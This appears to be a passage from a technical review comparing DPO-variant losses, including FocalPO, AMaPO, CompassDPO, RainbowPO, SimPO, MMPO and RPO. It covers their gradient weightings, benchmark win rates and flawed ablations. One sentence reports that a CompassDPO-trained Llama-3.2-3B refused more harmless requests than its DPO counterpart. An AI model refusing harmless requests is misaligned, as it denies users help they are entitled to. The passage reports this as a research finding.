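Hu and colleagues checked the theory on three responses with true preference weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With λ at 0.00001, DPO and IPO converged on the first response alone, while Hu and colleagues' own loss, EXPO, recovered the three weights. One version of EXPO uses one term to match the model's odds to the judges' choices, without the reference policy, and a separate term to penalize departures from that policy. EXPO therefore falls outside the family because of how the reference policy enters the loss.

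Hu and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B models and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The length-controlled win rates were 16.7% for DPO, 13.3% for IPO and 20.3% for the version of EXPO they tested. EXPO leads DPO by 3.6 points, about as much as DPO leads IPO, although DPO and IPO belong to the same family and EXPO does not. Each figure comes from a single setting, and they took the DPO and IPO settings from an earlier study that used a different batch size. As with the scores in Raheja and Pochhi's survey, the gap between DPO and IPO therefore cannot be attributed to f.

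## Reweighting the training pairs: hard pairs, easy pairs and outliers

Several later methods keep DPO's logistic outer function and adjust the gradient weights directly. They assume that the result depends on how much the model learns from pairs it ranks wrongly, relative to pairs it already ranks correctly. If so, raising the weight of misranked pairs and lowering it should have opposite effects. FocalPO lowers it and AMaPO raises it, yet both papers report gains over DPO.

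### What the unweighted loss removes

The earliest evidence that the weight matters is the degeneration that Rafailov and colleagues saw when they dropped the coefficient σ(−βρ) from DPO's gradient.

Removing the weight from DPO removes the tie to the reference policy as well as the emphasis on hard pairs, because the reference policy influences training only through the weight. This is true at any β. The unweighted loss, −βρ, also has no minimum, so training can keep lowering it indefinitely by making the rejected response less likely.

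The hinge loss helps to separate these effects because it stops updating on a pair once the margin is large enough, but puts no extra emphasis on badly misranked pairs. It did about as well as the logistic loss in the previous section's sweeps. The unweighted loss therefore probably fails because its updates never fade, and the lack of extra emphasis on hard pairs may matter little. A cleaner test would give every pair in a batch the average of that batch's DPO weights, so that updates fade much as they do in DPO but without the extra emphasis on hard pairs.

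### Two pairs under five weightings

As before, z = βρ, and p = σ(z) is the probability that the loss assigns to the recorded preference. Apart from the common factor β, DPO's weight on each pair is 1 − p.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, start from an earlier finding, in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs despite giving them the most weight. They adapt the focal loss from computer vision, which multiplies a classifier's loss by a factor that shrinks for easy examples. Theirs shrinks for hard ones. The loss is −pᵏ log p, with k = 0.05, and differentiating it gives the weight

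(1 − p) · pᵏ · (1 + k log p)

Neither of the two new factors can exceed 1, so FocalPO never gives a pair more weight than DPO does. It reduces the weight of misranked pairs more than that of well-ranked ones.

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, make the opposite diagnosis. They argue that existing losses waste effort on well-ranked pairs and do too little to correct misranked ones. Their method keeps SimPO's length-averaged score but replaces its constant target margin with a separate target for each pair, computed from the current batch. If z is now SimPO's scaled margin, and μ and s are its mean and standard deviation over the batch, then

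d = μ(μ − z)/s

target margin m = β · eᵈ if d > 0, and 0 otherwise

weight = σ(m − z)

When μ is positive, pairs below the batch mean get a target and pairs above it get none.

The table applies these formulas to a misranked pair (z = −2), a barely well-ranked pair (z = 0.5) and a clearly well-ranked pair (z = 2), all with β = 1. SimPO has a target margin of 1. The AMaPO weights are for a hypothetical batch with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The misranked pair then has d = 1.5 and a target of 4.48, so its weight is σ(6.48), or almost 1. The clearly well-ranked pair has a negative d, so it has no target and its weight is the same as under DPO. The row for the original focal loss uses a factor of 1 − p, which Liu, Yu and colleagues tested as a contrast.

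| Loss | z = −2 | z = 0.5 | z = 2 | Weight at −2 divided by weight at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.119 | 7.4 |
| FocalPO | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.118 | 6.0 |
| Original focal loss | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.028 | 36 |
| SimPO | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.269 | 3.5 |
| AMaPO | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.119 | 8.4 |

FocalPO and AMaPO each shift the ratio slightly in the intended direction. Under DPO, the ratio for margins of −2 and 2 is e^(2β), so a small change in β has the same effect on these two pairs. DPO matches FocalPO's ratio at β = 0.90 and AMaPO's at β = 1.06. SimPO's constant target brings the ratio much closer to 1 than FocalPO does.

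At z = −10, FocalPO's weight is 0.30 while DPO's is 1.00, so FocalPO acts mainly as a filter on extreme outliers. Liu, Yu and colleagues describe its weight as highest for margins close to zero, but at k = 0.05 the formula peaks near z = −2.2, among misranked pairs. AMaPO can add little weight to the misranked pair, because DPO already gives it a weight of 0.88 and a logistic weight cannot exceed 1. It adds much more to the pair at 0.5, which the model already ranks correctly. If the batch mean is negative, the sign of d flips and the targets go to the pairs above the mean, which is contrary to the method's purpose.

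The two methods also define misranked pairs differently. FocalPO measures the margin relative to the reference policy, so when training starts from that policy, every pair has a margin of zero and none is misranked. AMaPO uses the trained model's own probabilities, so a pair can be badly misranked before the first update. The two methods may therefore treat largely different pairs as "hard".

### What the two methods gained

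Both papers report length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FocalPO | Llama-3-8B Instruct | 48.2 | 53.7 | 54.7 |
| FocalPO | Mistral-7B Base | 20.6 | 17.0 | 23.9 |
| AMaPO | Llama-3-8B Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| AMaPO | Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 46.1 |
| AMaPO | Mistral-7B Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 24.3 |
| AMaPO | Mistral-7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 34.5 |

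FocalPO leads DPO by 6.5 points on Llama and 3.3 on Mistral. Without the length correction, the leads fall to 2.3 and 1.8 points, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, they are 1.5 and 0.7. On Llama, Liu, Yu and colleagues tried four learning rates for each method and reported the best result. On Mistral, they gave both methods the same published settings, with β at 0.01. They report no search over β for either model. This is a serious gap because a 10% change in β can imitate the new weighting on moderately misranked pairs. At β = 0.01, z = −10 corresponds to a margin of −1,000, so FocalPO's outlier filter can hardly have affected training on Mistral.

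To test the direction of the change, they also trained a model with the original focal loss, which shifts weight towards misranked pairs. It did worse than DPO, and FocalPO did better. However, the original focal loss changes the weighting much more than FocalPO does. For the pairs in the table, it multiplies DPO's ratio by about five, while FocalPO reduces the ratio by about a fifth. The experiment shows that a strong emphasis on misranked pairs hurt at the learning rate they used, but it doesn't show whether a mild emphasis like AMaPO's would.

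Tuning is less of a concern for AMaPO, because Deng and colleagues searched four learning rates for every method, with three values of β for DPO, four for AMaPO, and twelve combinations of β and target margin for SimPO. The baseline is a bigger problem. AMaPO leads DPO by 5.8 to 9.2 points, but some of that lead may come from the length averaging and lack of a reference policy that it inherits from SimPO. The comparison with SimPO comes closer to isolating the adaptive target, and there AMaPO leads by 1.4 to 4.4 points, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.5 points on the individual win rates.

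The ablations do not consistently favour the intended weighting. When Deng and colleagues stopped setting the target to zero for well-ranked pairs, which gives those pairs more weight, the win rate of Llama-3-8B Base fell from 26.4% to 22.3%. The same change raised the Instruct model's win rate from 46.1% to 48.6% but lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test with multi-turn questions, from 7.2 to 6.7. The two models also had different training data. The Base model trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from several models, while the Instruct model trained on its own answers, ranked by a reward model.

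AMaPO's targets also depend on the batch. On Llama-3-8B Base, with the number of updates held fixed, its win rate fell from 27.9% with batches of 16 to 26.4% with 32 and 22.1% with 64, which is level with SimPO. This spread of 5.8 points is larger than any of AMaPO's leads over SimPO, although Deng and colleagues describe the method as robust to batch size.

If extra weight helps the model correct its errors, its ranking accuracy should rise. RM-Bench measures this accuracy on pairs of answers, including hard cases where the better answer is the worse written one. On these hard cases, AMaPO was right 25.4% of the time on Mistral-7B Base, compared with 23.5% for SimPO and 18.7% for DPO. Guessing would give 50%, and the model trained with AMaPO still preferred the better-written wrong answer about three times in four. On Mistral-7B Instruct, AMaPO scored 15.9%, below SimPO's 17.8%. Larger batches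 slightly improved accuracy on the hard cases but lowered the win rate, so better ranking did not lead to better generated text.

### Cutting back the outliers

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights in the same direction as FocalPO, but much more. The experiments train models to avoid harmful answers, using about 27,000 safety-labelled pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. In the paper's DPO run on Pythia-2.8B, a small share of each batch came to supply most of the gradient, while accuracy on held-out pairs stopped improving or fell. That run lasted three epochs and the comparison run with CompassDPO only one, so the longer training may explain part of the difference.

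CompassDPO has two controls. One, which they call directional, mixes a pair's loss with the loss it would have if the labels were swapped. If the swapped loss has a share w, the pair's weight becomes

(1 − w)(1 − p) − wp = 1 − p − w

The control therefore subtracts w from DPO's weight. For our misranked pair at z = −2, the weight drops from 0.88 to 0.58 when w is 0.3, and to −0.12 when w is 1. A negative weight trains the model toward the opposite label. The method applies w only to the pairs with the most negative margins, caps its batch average at 0.3, and introduces it only after 30% of the run. Without that delay, CompassDPO could do worse than plain DPO. Liu, Yang and colleagues explain that negative margins early in training often occur because the model is still unstable.

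The other control limits the size of updates. It moves the losses of the 30% of pairs with the highest losses in a batch part of the way down to a threshold. With the threshold held fixed, moving a loss a fraction λ of the way down multiplies the pair's weight by 1 − λ. Liu, Yang and colleagues call this soft capping and stress that it preserves the gradients of hard pairs, but their formulas remove much of those gradients. In a batch whose margins balance around zero, the average λ in this high-loss tail is 0.87 before they clip values above 1. A pair whose excess loss is more than about 15% above the tail's average then has no gradient.

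In the ablation on Pythia-2.8B, limiting the size of updates and directional control each improved on DPO when used alone. Limiting update size helped more, and using both worked best. GPT-4.1 mini judged the full method's answers safer than the dataset's chosen ones on 59.9% of test prompts, up from 44.2%. One safety classifier flagged 13% of its answers as unsafe, compared with 57% of DPO's.

Both controls change only the number that multiplies a pair's gradient, so the ablation compares two ways of reducing the weight of misranked pairs. One removes weight from nearly a third of the batch throughout training, while the other targets fewer pairs and starts late. The first could produce the larger gain because it affects more pairs for longer. Raising the directional limit from 0.05 to 0.4 made little difference, which is evidence against this explanation, but Liu, Yang and colleagues varied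 the limit only with the other control in place.

Tuning also favours CompassDPO on Pythia-2.8B, because the CompassDPO paper explored several of the method's settings on that model with the same test prompts, while every method in the comparison shared one β and one learning rate. However, the settings did transfer to three larger models from the Llama and Qwen families, where CompassDPO beat DPO by 12 to 15 points.

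### Data noise or step size

On Mistral-7B Base with UltraFeedback pairs, FocalPO reaches 23.9% and AMaPO 24.3%, compared with DPO baselines of 20.6% and 15.1% in their respective papers. The two methods move the weights in opposite directions, yet their scores differ by only 0.4 points, while the DPO baselines differ by 5.5. The supervised starting models and other settings may differ between the papers, but the gap between the baselines is large enough to account for much of either gain.

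One possible explanation is that whether to raise or lower the weight of misranked pairs depends on the data. Training should ignore a misranked pair if it is mislabeled, but give it more weight if the label is correct and the model has yet to learn it. Lowering the weight would then help on noisy data, and raising it would help on clean data. AMaPO's opposite ablation results on Base and Instruct are compatible with this, although both the model and the data differed between the two settings.

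Liu, Yang and colleagues tested part of the idea in *CompassDPO* by swapping the labels of up to 30% of the training pairs for Pythia-2.8B. If CompassDPO worked mainly by ignoring wrong labels, its lead over DPO should have grown with the noise. Instead, its lead in win rate shrank from 15.7 to 13.3 points, and its lead on the classifier's unsafe rate grew only from 44 to 47 points. Most of the benefit was therefore present before any labels were swapped, although the original data already contained some wrong labels.

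The other explanation is that reweighting changes how far the model moves. Deng and colleagues use Adam, which normalizes its step size. If a method cuts the weight of misranked pairs, the remaining pairs make up more of each step, much as if they had a higher learning rate. Raising the weight of misranked pairs has the opposite effect. Deng and colleagues advise a slightly higher learning rate for AMaPO than for SimPO because AMaPO's gradients are smaller, and they warn that the learning rate can affect performance significantly.

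Two other DPO variants in the *CompassDPO* comparison make this explanation more plausible. Each shifts every pair's weight by the same constant, without singling out suspicious pairs. cDPO mixes in the swapped loss at a rate ε, which subtracts ε from every weight. rDPO corrects for an assumed share ε of flipped labels, which adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to every weight.

| Model | cDPO | DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
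| Pythia-2.8B | 45.3 | 44.2 | 46.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.9 | 73.7 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.5 | 69.2 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.7 | 75.8 | 82.7 |

On the three larger models, adding the same amount to every weight raised the win rate by 7 to 13 points. With this addition, training keeps widening margins that DPO would by then barely change. DPO with a lower β, a higher learning rate or more steps would also widen them, and might have produced much of the same improvement. On Llama-3.2-3B, the model trained with CompassDPO also refused more harmless requests than the one trained with DPO, as one would expect if CompassDPO had simply pushed the model further towards caution. However, adding a constant also shrinks the ratio between the weights of misranked and well-ranked pairs, so rDPO doesn't test step size alone.

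An experiment that separates these explanations would need several controls:

- Raise and lower the relative weight of misranked pairs by the same factor, using one definition of "misranked" and otherwise identical losses.
- Rescale each batch's update to a fixed size, so that reweighting only redistributes it among the pairs.
- Add a run that shuffles the new weights among the pairs in each batch. It keeps the spread of weights but breaks their link to difficulty.
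- Sweep β and the learning rate for every version, including plain DPO, and compare the models at equal KL divergence.
- Repeat everything with added label noise.

If pair difficulty matters, the gain should disappear in the shuffled run. If label noise determines which of the two weightings works better, the better one should change as the share of flipped labels grows. If step size explains the results, well-tuned DPO should match both weightings.

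None of the papers on FocalPO, AMaPO and CompassDPO reports this experiment. The closest evidence is Tang and colleagues' sweep of outer functions, which includes two losses that treat outliers in opposite ways. Compared with its weight at z = 0, a pair at z = −5 gets 148 times the weight under the exponential loss and 5% of the weight under the Savage loss. These two weightings differ far more than those of FocalPO and AMaPO, yet with β swept for each loss, the best models were about equally good at similar KL divergences. This suggests that β and step size matter more than the shape of the weighting, although the models were small and the sampling error could hide an effect as large as most of AMaPO's leads over SimPO.

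## Adding components one at a time: length, target margin, reference and score shape

Reweighting changes how strongly each pair affects training, but many DPO variants change the score, the target margin or the reference policy instead. Most make several of these changes at once, so when one outperforms DPO, we can't tell which change is responsible. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) splits more than ten variants into seven components and tests the components alone and in combination.

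### Seven components of a loss

- **Length normalization** divides a response's log-ratio by its number of tokens.
- **The link function** is the outer function f.
- **Home advantage** is a constant target margin γ, subtracted inside f.
- **The reference policy** can be the SFT model, a mixture, or absent.
- **Contextual scaling** multiplies the margin by a factor φ, which is larger when the reference policy's next-token predictions have low entropy. In effect, each pair gets its own β.
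- **Rejection sampling** changes the training pairs and leaves the loss alone. It generates many answers to a prompt, keeps high-reward answers more often, and pairs the best and worst of those it keeps.
- **The SFT loss** adds the term −λ log π(y⁺|x).

The mixed reference policy is Zhao and colleagues' own proposal. They treat SimPO's target margin as a hidden reference whose average log-probability per token is always γ higher for the chosen response. They then mix the two references, with weight α on the SFT model and 1 − α on the hidden policy. If a(y) is the trained model's average log-probability per token and a_ref(y) is the SFT model's, the quantity inside f becomes

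β[a(y⁺) − a(y⁻)] − αβ[a_ref(y⁺) − a_ref(y⁻)] − (1 − α)γ

Setting α to 1 gives length-normalized DPO, and setting it to 0 gives SimPO. Mixing the two therefore weakens the reference policy and adds a target margin at the same time. The formula gives this margin as (1 − α)γ, but the paper's definition of the hidden policy implies (1 − α)βγ. At the final settings of α = 0.25, β = 10 and γ = 0.1, the target is 0.075 by the formula and 0.75 by the definition.

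### What each component added

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, the model wrote five answers, the reward model ArmoRM scored them, and the best and worst formed the training pair. Most runs made three passes through the data. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged them again as a check.

Their tuned DPO baseline reached a length-controlled win rate of 41.88% with GPT-4 as judge. The table shows how much this rate changed when they added a single component. The number in brackets is the average change in win rate across both judges, with and without length control.

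| Component | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalized DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +2.39 (+1.76) | – |
| Reference mixing | −1.70 (+0.04) | +3.18 (+1.59) |
| Contextual scaling | −0.74 (+0.16) | +1.65 (+0.35) |
| Rejection sampling | +0.99 (+0.09) | −1.05 (−0.93) |
| Target margin | −0.18 (−0.74) | −1.50 (−0.51) |
| Squared outer function | −2.35 (−1.21) | not reported |
| SFT loss | not reported | −4.37 (−2.26) |

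The squared loss, the target margin and the SFT loss brought no gain on average, and Zhao and colleagues left them out of the final method. They also left out rejection sampling, which did not combine well with length normalization.

Some of these rows test their component only weakly. The run that added a target margin to DPO used γ = 0.001, which changes a pair's initial weight from 0.5 to 0.50025. It also halved β, so the small drop cannot be due to the margin. Better evidence comes from a sweep of margins up to 0.5, in which the win rate fell steadily as γ rose.

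The result in the SFT row depends on how strong the SFT term was. As Zhao and colleagues write the loss, the SFT term sums log-probability over tokens, while the preference term averages it. For a 400-token response with β = 10 and λ = 0.1, the SFT term's gradient on the chosen response's log-probability is initially eight times as large as the preference term's. The result is therefore evidence against a dominant SFT term, but it doesn't show whether a mild one would hurt.

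Even the gain from length normalization can't be attributed to normalization alone. Zhao and colleagues state that they kept the learning rate fixed when they added it, but their table of settings shows an increase from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. They also raised β from 0.01 to 10. Averaging over tokens requires a higher β, but for a 400-token response, a β of 10 still multiplies the summed log-ratio by 10/400 = 0.025, which is 2.5 times the earlier 0.01.

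They built the final method by adding components in a fixed order. While doing so, they changed the warm-up, when the learning rate rises to its full value, from 10% of training to 150 steps. They then removed each loss component separately from the finished method. All figures are length-controlled win rates or changes in them.

| Step | Gain, GPT-4 judge | Gain, Llama judge | Change on removal, GPT-4 | Change on removal, Llama |
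|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +2.39 | +3.59 | −5.98 | −6.51 |
| Reference mixing | +3.18 | +0.54 | −1.14 | +0.70 |
| New warm-up | +1.07 | +1.46 | – | – |
| Contextual scaling | +3.14 | +0.57 | −3.14 | −0.57 |
| Final win rate | 51.66 | 63.94 | | |

Length normalization is the only component with a large effect under both judges. With Llama as judge, contextual scaling adds about half a point, and removing reference mixing from the finished method slightly improves it. Only the GPT-4 scores support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that every component is necessary.

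Contextual scaling also changes the overall strength of β. If a pair's normalized entropy is 0.05, φ is −log 0.05, or about 3, which triples that pair's β. Zhao and colleagues kept β at the same value when they added φ. Replacing φ with its average would show whether the variation between pairs matters.

### How order changes the credit

Length normalization and reference mixing interact, and the four relevant win rates show what that does to an ablation.

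| | SFT model as reference | Mixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-ratio | 41.88 | 40.18 |
| Averaged log-ratio | 44.27 | 47.45 |

Together the two components add 5.57 points. When length normalization is added first, it contributes 2.39 points and mixing contributes 3.18. When mixing is added first, it appears to lower performance by 1.70 points, and length normalization then adds 7.27. Averaged over both orders, length normalization contributes 4.83 points and mixing 0.74. Zhao and colleagues added length normalization first, which makes mixing look like the larger contributor. A search that kept only components that helped on their own would have discarded mixing.

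Differences in response length may explain the interaction. Longer responses have lower total log-probability because every token adds a negative number. In DPO, the reference policy's total cancels the trained model's total at the start of training. With α = 0.25, only a quarter of it cancels. Suppose both responses average −0.5 per token and the chosen one is 100 tokens longer. With β = 0.01, the scaled margin starts at 0.75 × 0.01 × (−50), or about −0.38, so the pair counts as misranked merely because the chosen response is longer. Averaging over tokens removes this penalty. The higher learning rate used with length normalization may also explain part of the interaction.

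Another comparison suggests that chance or training details could account for much of the remaining improvement. Length-normalized DPO with contextual scaling scored 45.92% with the old warm-up. The finished method without reference mixing has the same loss, but it scored 50.52% with the new warm-up. This 4.6-point gap is larger than the gain from any single step in building the method. The new warm-up improved plain DPO by only 1.77 points, to 43.65%.

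The change in warm-up may even have been negligible. If each batch held 128 pairs, three passes through UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 prompts would take about 1,430 steps, and 10% of that is 143 steps, almost the same as 150. In that case the gap would mostly reflect variation between training runs. The reported standard error of about 0.8 points doesn't measure that variation, because AlpacaEval computes it over test prompts, not repeated training runs.

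With the new warm-up, SimPO scored 48.40% and length-normalized DPO with a mixed reference scored 48.52%, so keeping a quarter of the reference policy made almost no difference compared with dropping it.

### SimPO's ablation

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed the loss

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens. Their argument starts from how a trained model generates text. It uses its own probabilities at that stage, with no reference policy, while DPO trains a ratio to the reference. The two can disagree. Among training pairs that DPO's score ranked correctly, almost half had a lower average log-probability for the chosen response than for the rejected one. SimPO trains that average directly.

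Meng and colleagues removed length normalization and the target margin one at a time, using the Base and Instruct versions of Mistral-7B. As in the AMaPO experiments, only the Instruct model trained on its own answers. The results are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9 | 19.1 |
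| SimPO without a target margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |

Removing length normalization from SimPO lowered the two models' scores by 9.6 and 13.0 points, putting both below DPO. The models also produced long, repetitive text. On held-out answers, the correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues infer that DPO's reference policy corrects for some of the length bias.

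This agrees with the interaction in RainbowPO. Adding length normalization to DPO with its full reference raised the score by 2.39 points, but removing it when the reference had only a quarter of its weight lowered the score by 5.98. Removing it from SimPO, which has no reference, lowered the score even more. The models and data differ, so the sizes are not strictly comparable. The comparison within SimPO is also fair only if Meng and colleagues lowered β when they stopped averaging, because for a 400-token response, β = 2 on an average corresponds to β = 0.005 on a sum.

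The target margin added 4.7 points on Base but only 1.2 on Instruct. The tuned margin γ was 1.6 on Base and 0.3 on Instruct, so the Instruct test removed a much smaller margin. In a separate sweep, the win rate rose and then fell as γ increased, although the model's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs kept rising. Larger margins also lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses. Meng and colleagues found that a margin helped without a reference policy, but Zhao and colleagues found no benefit with the full reference policy present, so the effect of a margin may also depend on the reference.

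SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points across four combinations of model and data. However, SimPO was tuned over four times as many settings as DPO, which gave it more chances to find a favourable run. Deng and colleagues later used the same tuning budget for these two methods, and their AMaPO table has the same eight DPO and SimPO scores to the decimal, so it does not independently confirm the lead.

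Meng and colleagues' search for IPO was also narrow. It covered target margins from 0.5 to 50, and IPO finished 3.3 to 6.5 points behind DPO. Zhao and colleagues' best setting, in the form of IPO they give, was β = 0.001, which means a target of 500, ten times the largest that Meng and colleagues tried. At that target, a pair with a margin of 50 still has 90% of its initial weight, so the squared loss behaves almost like a linear one.

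Other abilities could decline even when the win rate rose. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 68.7% before preference training to 49.8% after DPO or 50.7% after SimPO.

### An ablation that cannot test the components

*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) proposed a loss called MMPO and reported four ablations on SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters. They found that length normalization improved average accuracy on ten language-understanding tasks but did not significantly improve the win rate. This seems to conflict with both earlier papers.

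The conflict disappears once we write out the loss in their published code. Each response gets a score s, the sum of its log-probability under the trained model and a number computed only from the frozen reference policy and fixed settings. The loss is

−log(e^(s⁺) + e^(s⁻)) − log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

Since σ(s⁺ − s⁻) = e^(s⁺)/(e^(s⁺) + e^(s⁻)), the second term equals −s⁺ + log(e^(s⁺) + e^(s⁻)), and the logarithms of the sum cancel, leaving a loss of −s⁺. This has the same gradient as −log π(y⁺|x), so MMPO is SFT on the chosen responses. The rejected responses, β and the target margin do not affect training.

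This explains Najafi and Fyshe's main finding, that MMPO is far less sensitive to β than DPO and SimPO. They attribute the stability mainly to the way they normalize the reference terms within each batch. It also changes what their ablations measured:

- Length normalization turned SFT on summed log-probabilities into SFT on averages. The experiment contains no preference comparison for it to affect.
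- Removing the batch normalization cannot change the gradient, because the normalized numbers are constants. Najafi and Fyshe nevertheless report a lower peak accuracy and a slightly higher win rate, which gives an idea of the variation between runs.
- Removing the −log σ term does change the loss. What remains raises the probability of both responses, and favours whichever has the higher score regardless of its label. The win rate again rose slightly.
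- Adding a term that rewards varied output lowered both accuracy and win rate.

The results still show how close SFT on chosen responses comes to DPO. With two language models as judges, MMPO beat the starting 360M model in up to 67.5% of length-controlled comparisons, and DPO in up to 71.8%. On Llama-3-8B, the peaks were 63.4% for MMPO and 64.5% for DPO.

Najafi and Fyshe also report that DPO consistently beat SimPO. Their formula for SimPO omits length normalization, and removing it made SimPO score below DPO in Meng and colleagues' ablation. If Najafi and Fyshe's code did average over tokens, the β values they tested (0.01, 0.05 and 0.5) were well below the 2 to 2.5 that SimPO needs.

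### Target margins taken from a reward model

A target margin need not be the same for every pair. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, propose a framework (RPO) in which a separate reward model supplies the target. If g is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, training tries to bring βρ close to ηg, where η sets the scale. The framework then offers a choice of how to measure the distance between the two:

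- The squared distance is ½(βρ − ηg)². Replacing ηg with the constant ½ for every pair gives IPO.
- The KL distance compares the preference probabilities σ(ηg) and σ(βρ). As ηg goes to infinity, the first probability becomes 1 and the loss becomes DPO.

In this framework, DPO is a loss with an infinite target. Sun and colleagues also include SimPO with γ = 0 by giving it a reference log-probability proportional to length, though they acknowledge that no valid probability distribution has this form. The match is also incomplete, because such a reference subtracts a fixed amount per token from the summed log-probability, while SimPO divides the sum by the number of tokens.

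Sun and colleagues, like Tang and colleagues in their summarization sweep, used one model for both the labels and the evaluation. They chose this design because MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much during training to distinguish the methods. The model, a large reward model called Nemotron-4-340B-RM, scored responses to 120,000 prompts from real conversations. Each pair consisted of the best response and a random one.

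The table shows win rates against the SFT model on new prompts of the same kind. The 8B figures are averages of three runs with 95% confidence intervals, and the 70B figures come from single runs.

| Loss | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 81.7 |
| SimPO | 71.6 ± 1.1 | 79.6 |
| RPO, KL distance | 69.1 ± 1.5 | 78.7 |
| RPO, squared distance | 63.3 ± 1.3 | 72.1 |
| KTO | 65.8 ± 3.0 | 68.9 |

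Setting the target margin from the judge's exact reward gap did not improve on DPO, which uses only which response won. This is surprising because the targets came from the same model that judged the outcome. One possible explanation is the tuning range, which allowed η to reach 100. At that value, a reward gap of 0.5 gives a target probability of σ(50), which is practically 1. A tuned run with the KL distance could therefore have been effectively the same as DPO.

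SimPO also showed no advantage over DPO. Their intervals overlap at 8B, and DPO scored higher at 70B. The judge's scores here were not corrected for length, whereas the comparisons that most favour SimPO use length-corrected win rates.

The squared distance did worse than the KL distance, by 5.8 and 6.6 points, although both aimed at the same kind of target. This may not contradict Tang and colleagues' finding that outer functions reach similar peaks, because the searches for the two distances covered very different targets. For a reward gap of 0.5, the ranges of β and η put the target margin between 5 and 167 for the squared distance and between 50 and 50,000 for the KL distance. Only the KL range includes the target of 500 that Zhao and colleagues found best for IPO.

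Sun and colleagues found larger effects when they changed the data, although using four responses per prompt instead of two made no significant difference. Three rounds of DPO on the 8B model, with new responses from the latest model each time, raised the win rate from 68.0% to 83.0%. Training on fresh responses throughout, with the KL distance and four responses per prompt, raised it from 70.2% to 78.6%. That gain required access to the true judge. When the 8B model instead learned its own reward model from the preference data, the same method reached only 57.3%.

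### The shape of the score

All the losses so far build their scores from logarithms. In DPO, the logarithm comes from the KL penalty in RLHF, so a different penalty should produce a different score. f-DPO and f-PO replace the KL divergence with other f-divergences.

Write u for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) and h for a convex function that defines the divergence, since f already stands for the outer function. The penalty is the average of h(u) over the reference policy's responses. Maximizing average reward minus β times this penalty, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives the condition

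r(x, y) − β h′(u) = a constant that depends only on the prompt

The constant cancels when we subtract one response's reward from the other's, just as Z(x) did for DPO. The score is therefore h′(u), the form that Zhao and colleagues list for f-DPO. This derivation assumes that the best policy gives every response nonzero probability, which the chi-squared divergence does not guarantee because its h′ stays finite as u falls to zero.

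Changing the score can give the two responses in a pair different weights in the gradient, which changing the outer function cannot do. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score h′(u) is u·h″(u) times the gradient of log π(y|x), so each response has its own multiplier. The table shows the multipliers for a chosen response whose probability has doubled and a rejected response whose probability has halved.

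| Divergence | Score, up to a constant | Multiplier | Chosen, u = 2 | Rejected, u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference policy, as in RLHF (DPO) | log u | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(u/(1 + u)) | 1/(1 + u) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| KL in the opposite direction | −1/u | 1/u | 0.5 | 2 |
| Chi-squared | u | u | 2 | 0.5 |

As with the outer functions, the first update has the same direction under all four scores, which begin to differ only as the probabilities move. The Jensen–Shannon score and the opposite KL push harder on the rejected response, while the chi-squared score pushes harder on the chosen one. If the imbalance between the two pushes contributes to likelihood displacement, the chi-squared score should reduce that displacement, which can be tested.

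Response length makes these differences extreme. If a rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 20, u is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The chi-squared score then barely pushes that response down any further, the opposite KL gives it a score of about −500 million, and the logistic loss has almost no gradient left for the pair. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens before applying the new shape would keep the ratios near 1 and make the change more gradual. A test of score shape therefore has to hold length normalization fixed, or it will mix the two effects.

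AlphaPO's title claims that reward shape matters for alignment. Testing that claim requires trying several shapes while keeping the outer function, reference policy and target margin fixed, and retuning β for each shape because the scale of the score changes with it.

ORPO shows why a comparison of named methods is not enough. Its score is the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the exponential of the average log-probability per token. The corresponding multiplier is 1/(1 − p), or 5 for a chosen response with p = 0.8 and 2.5 for a rejected one with p = 0.6. Zhao and colleagues prove that, when the chosen response has the higher p, ORPO's preference term is at most

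−log σ( [a(y⁺) − a(y⁻)] / (1 − p(y⁻)) )

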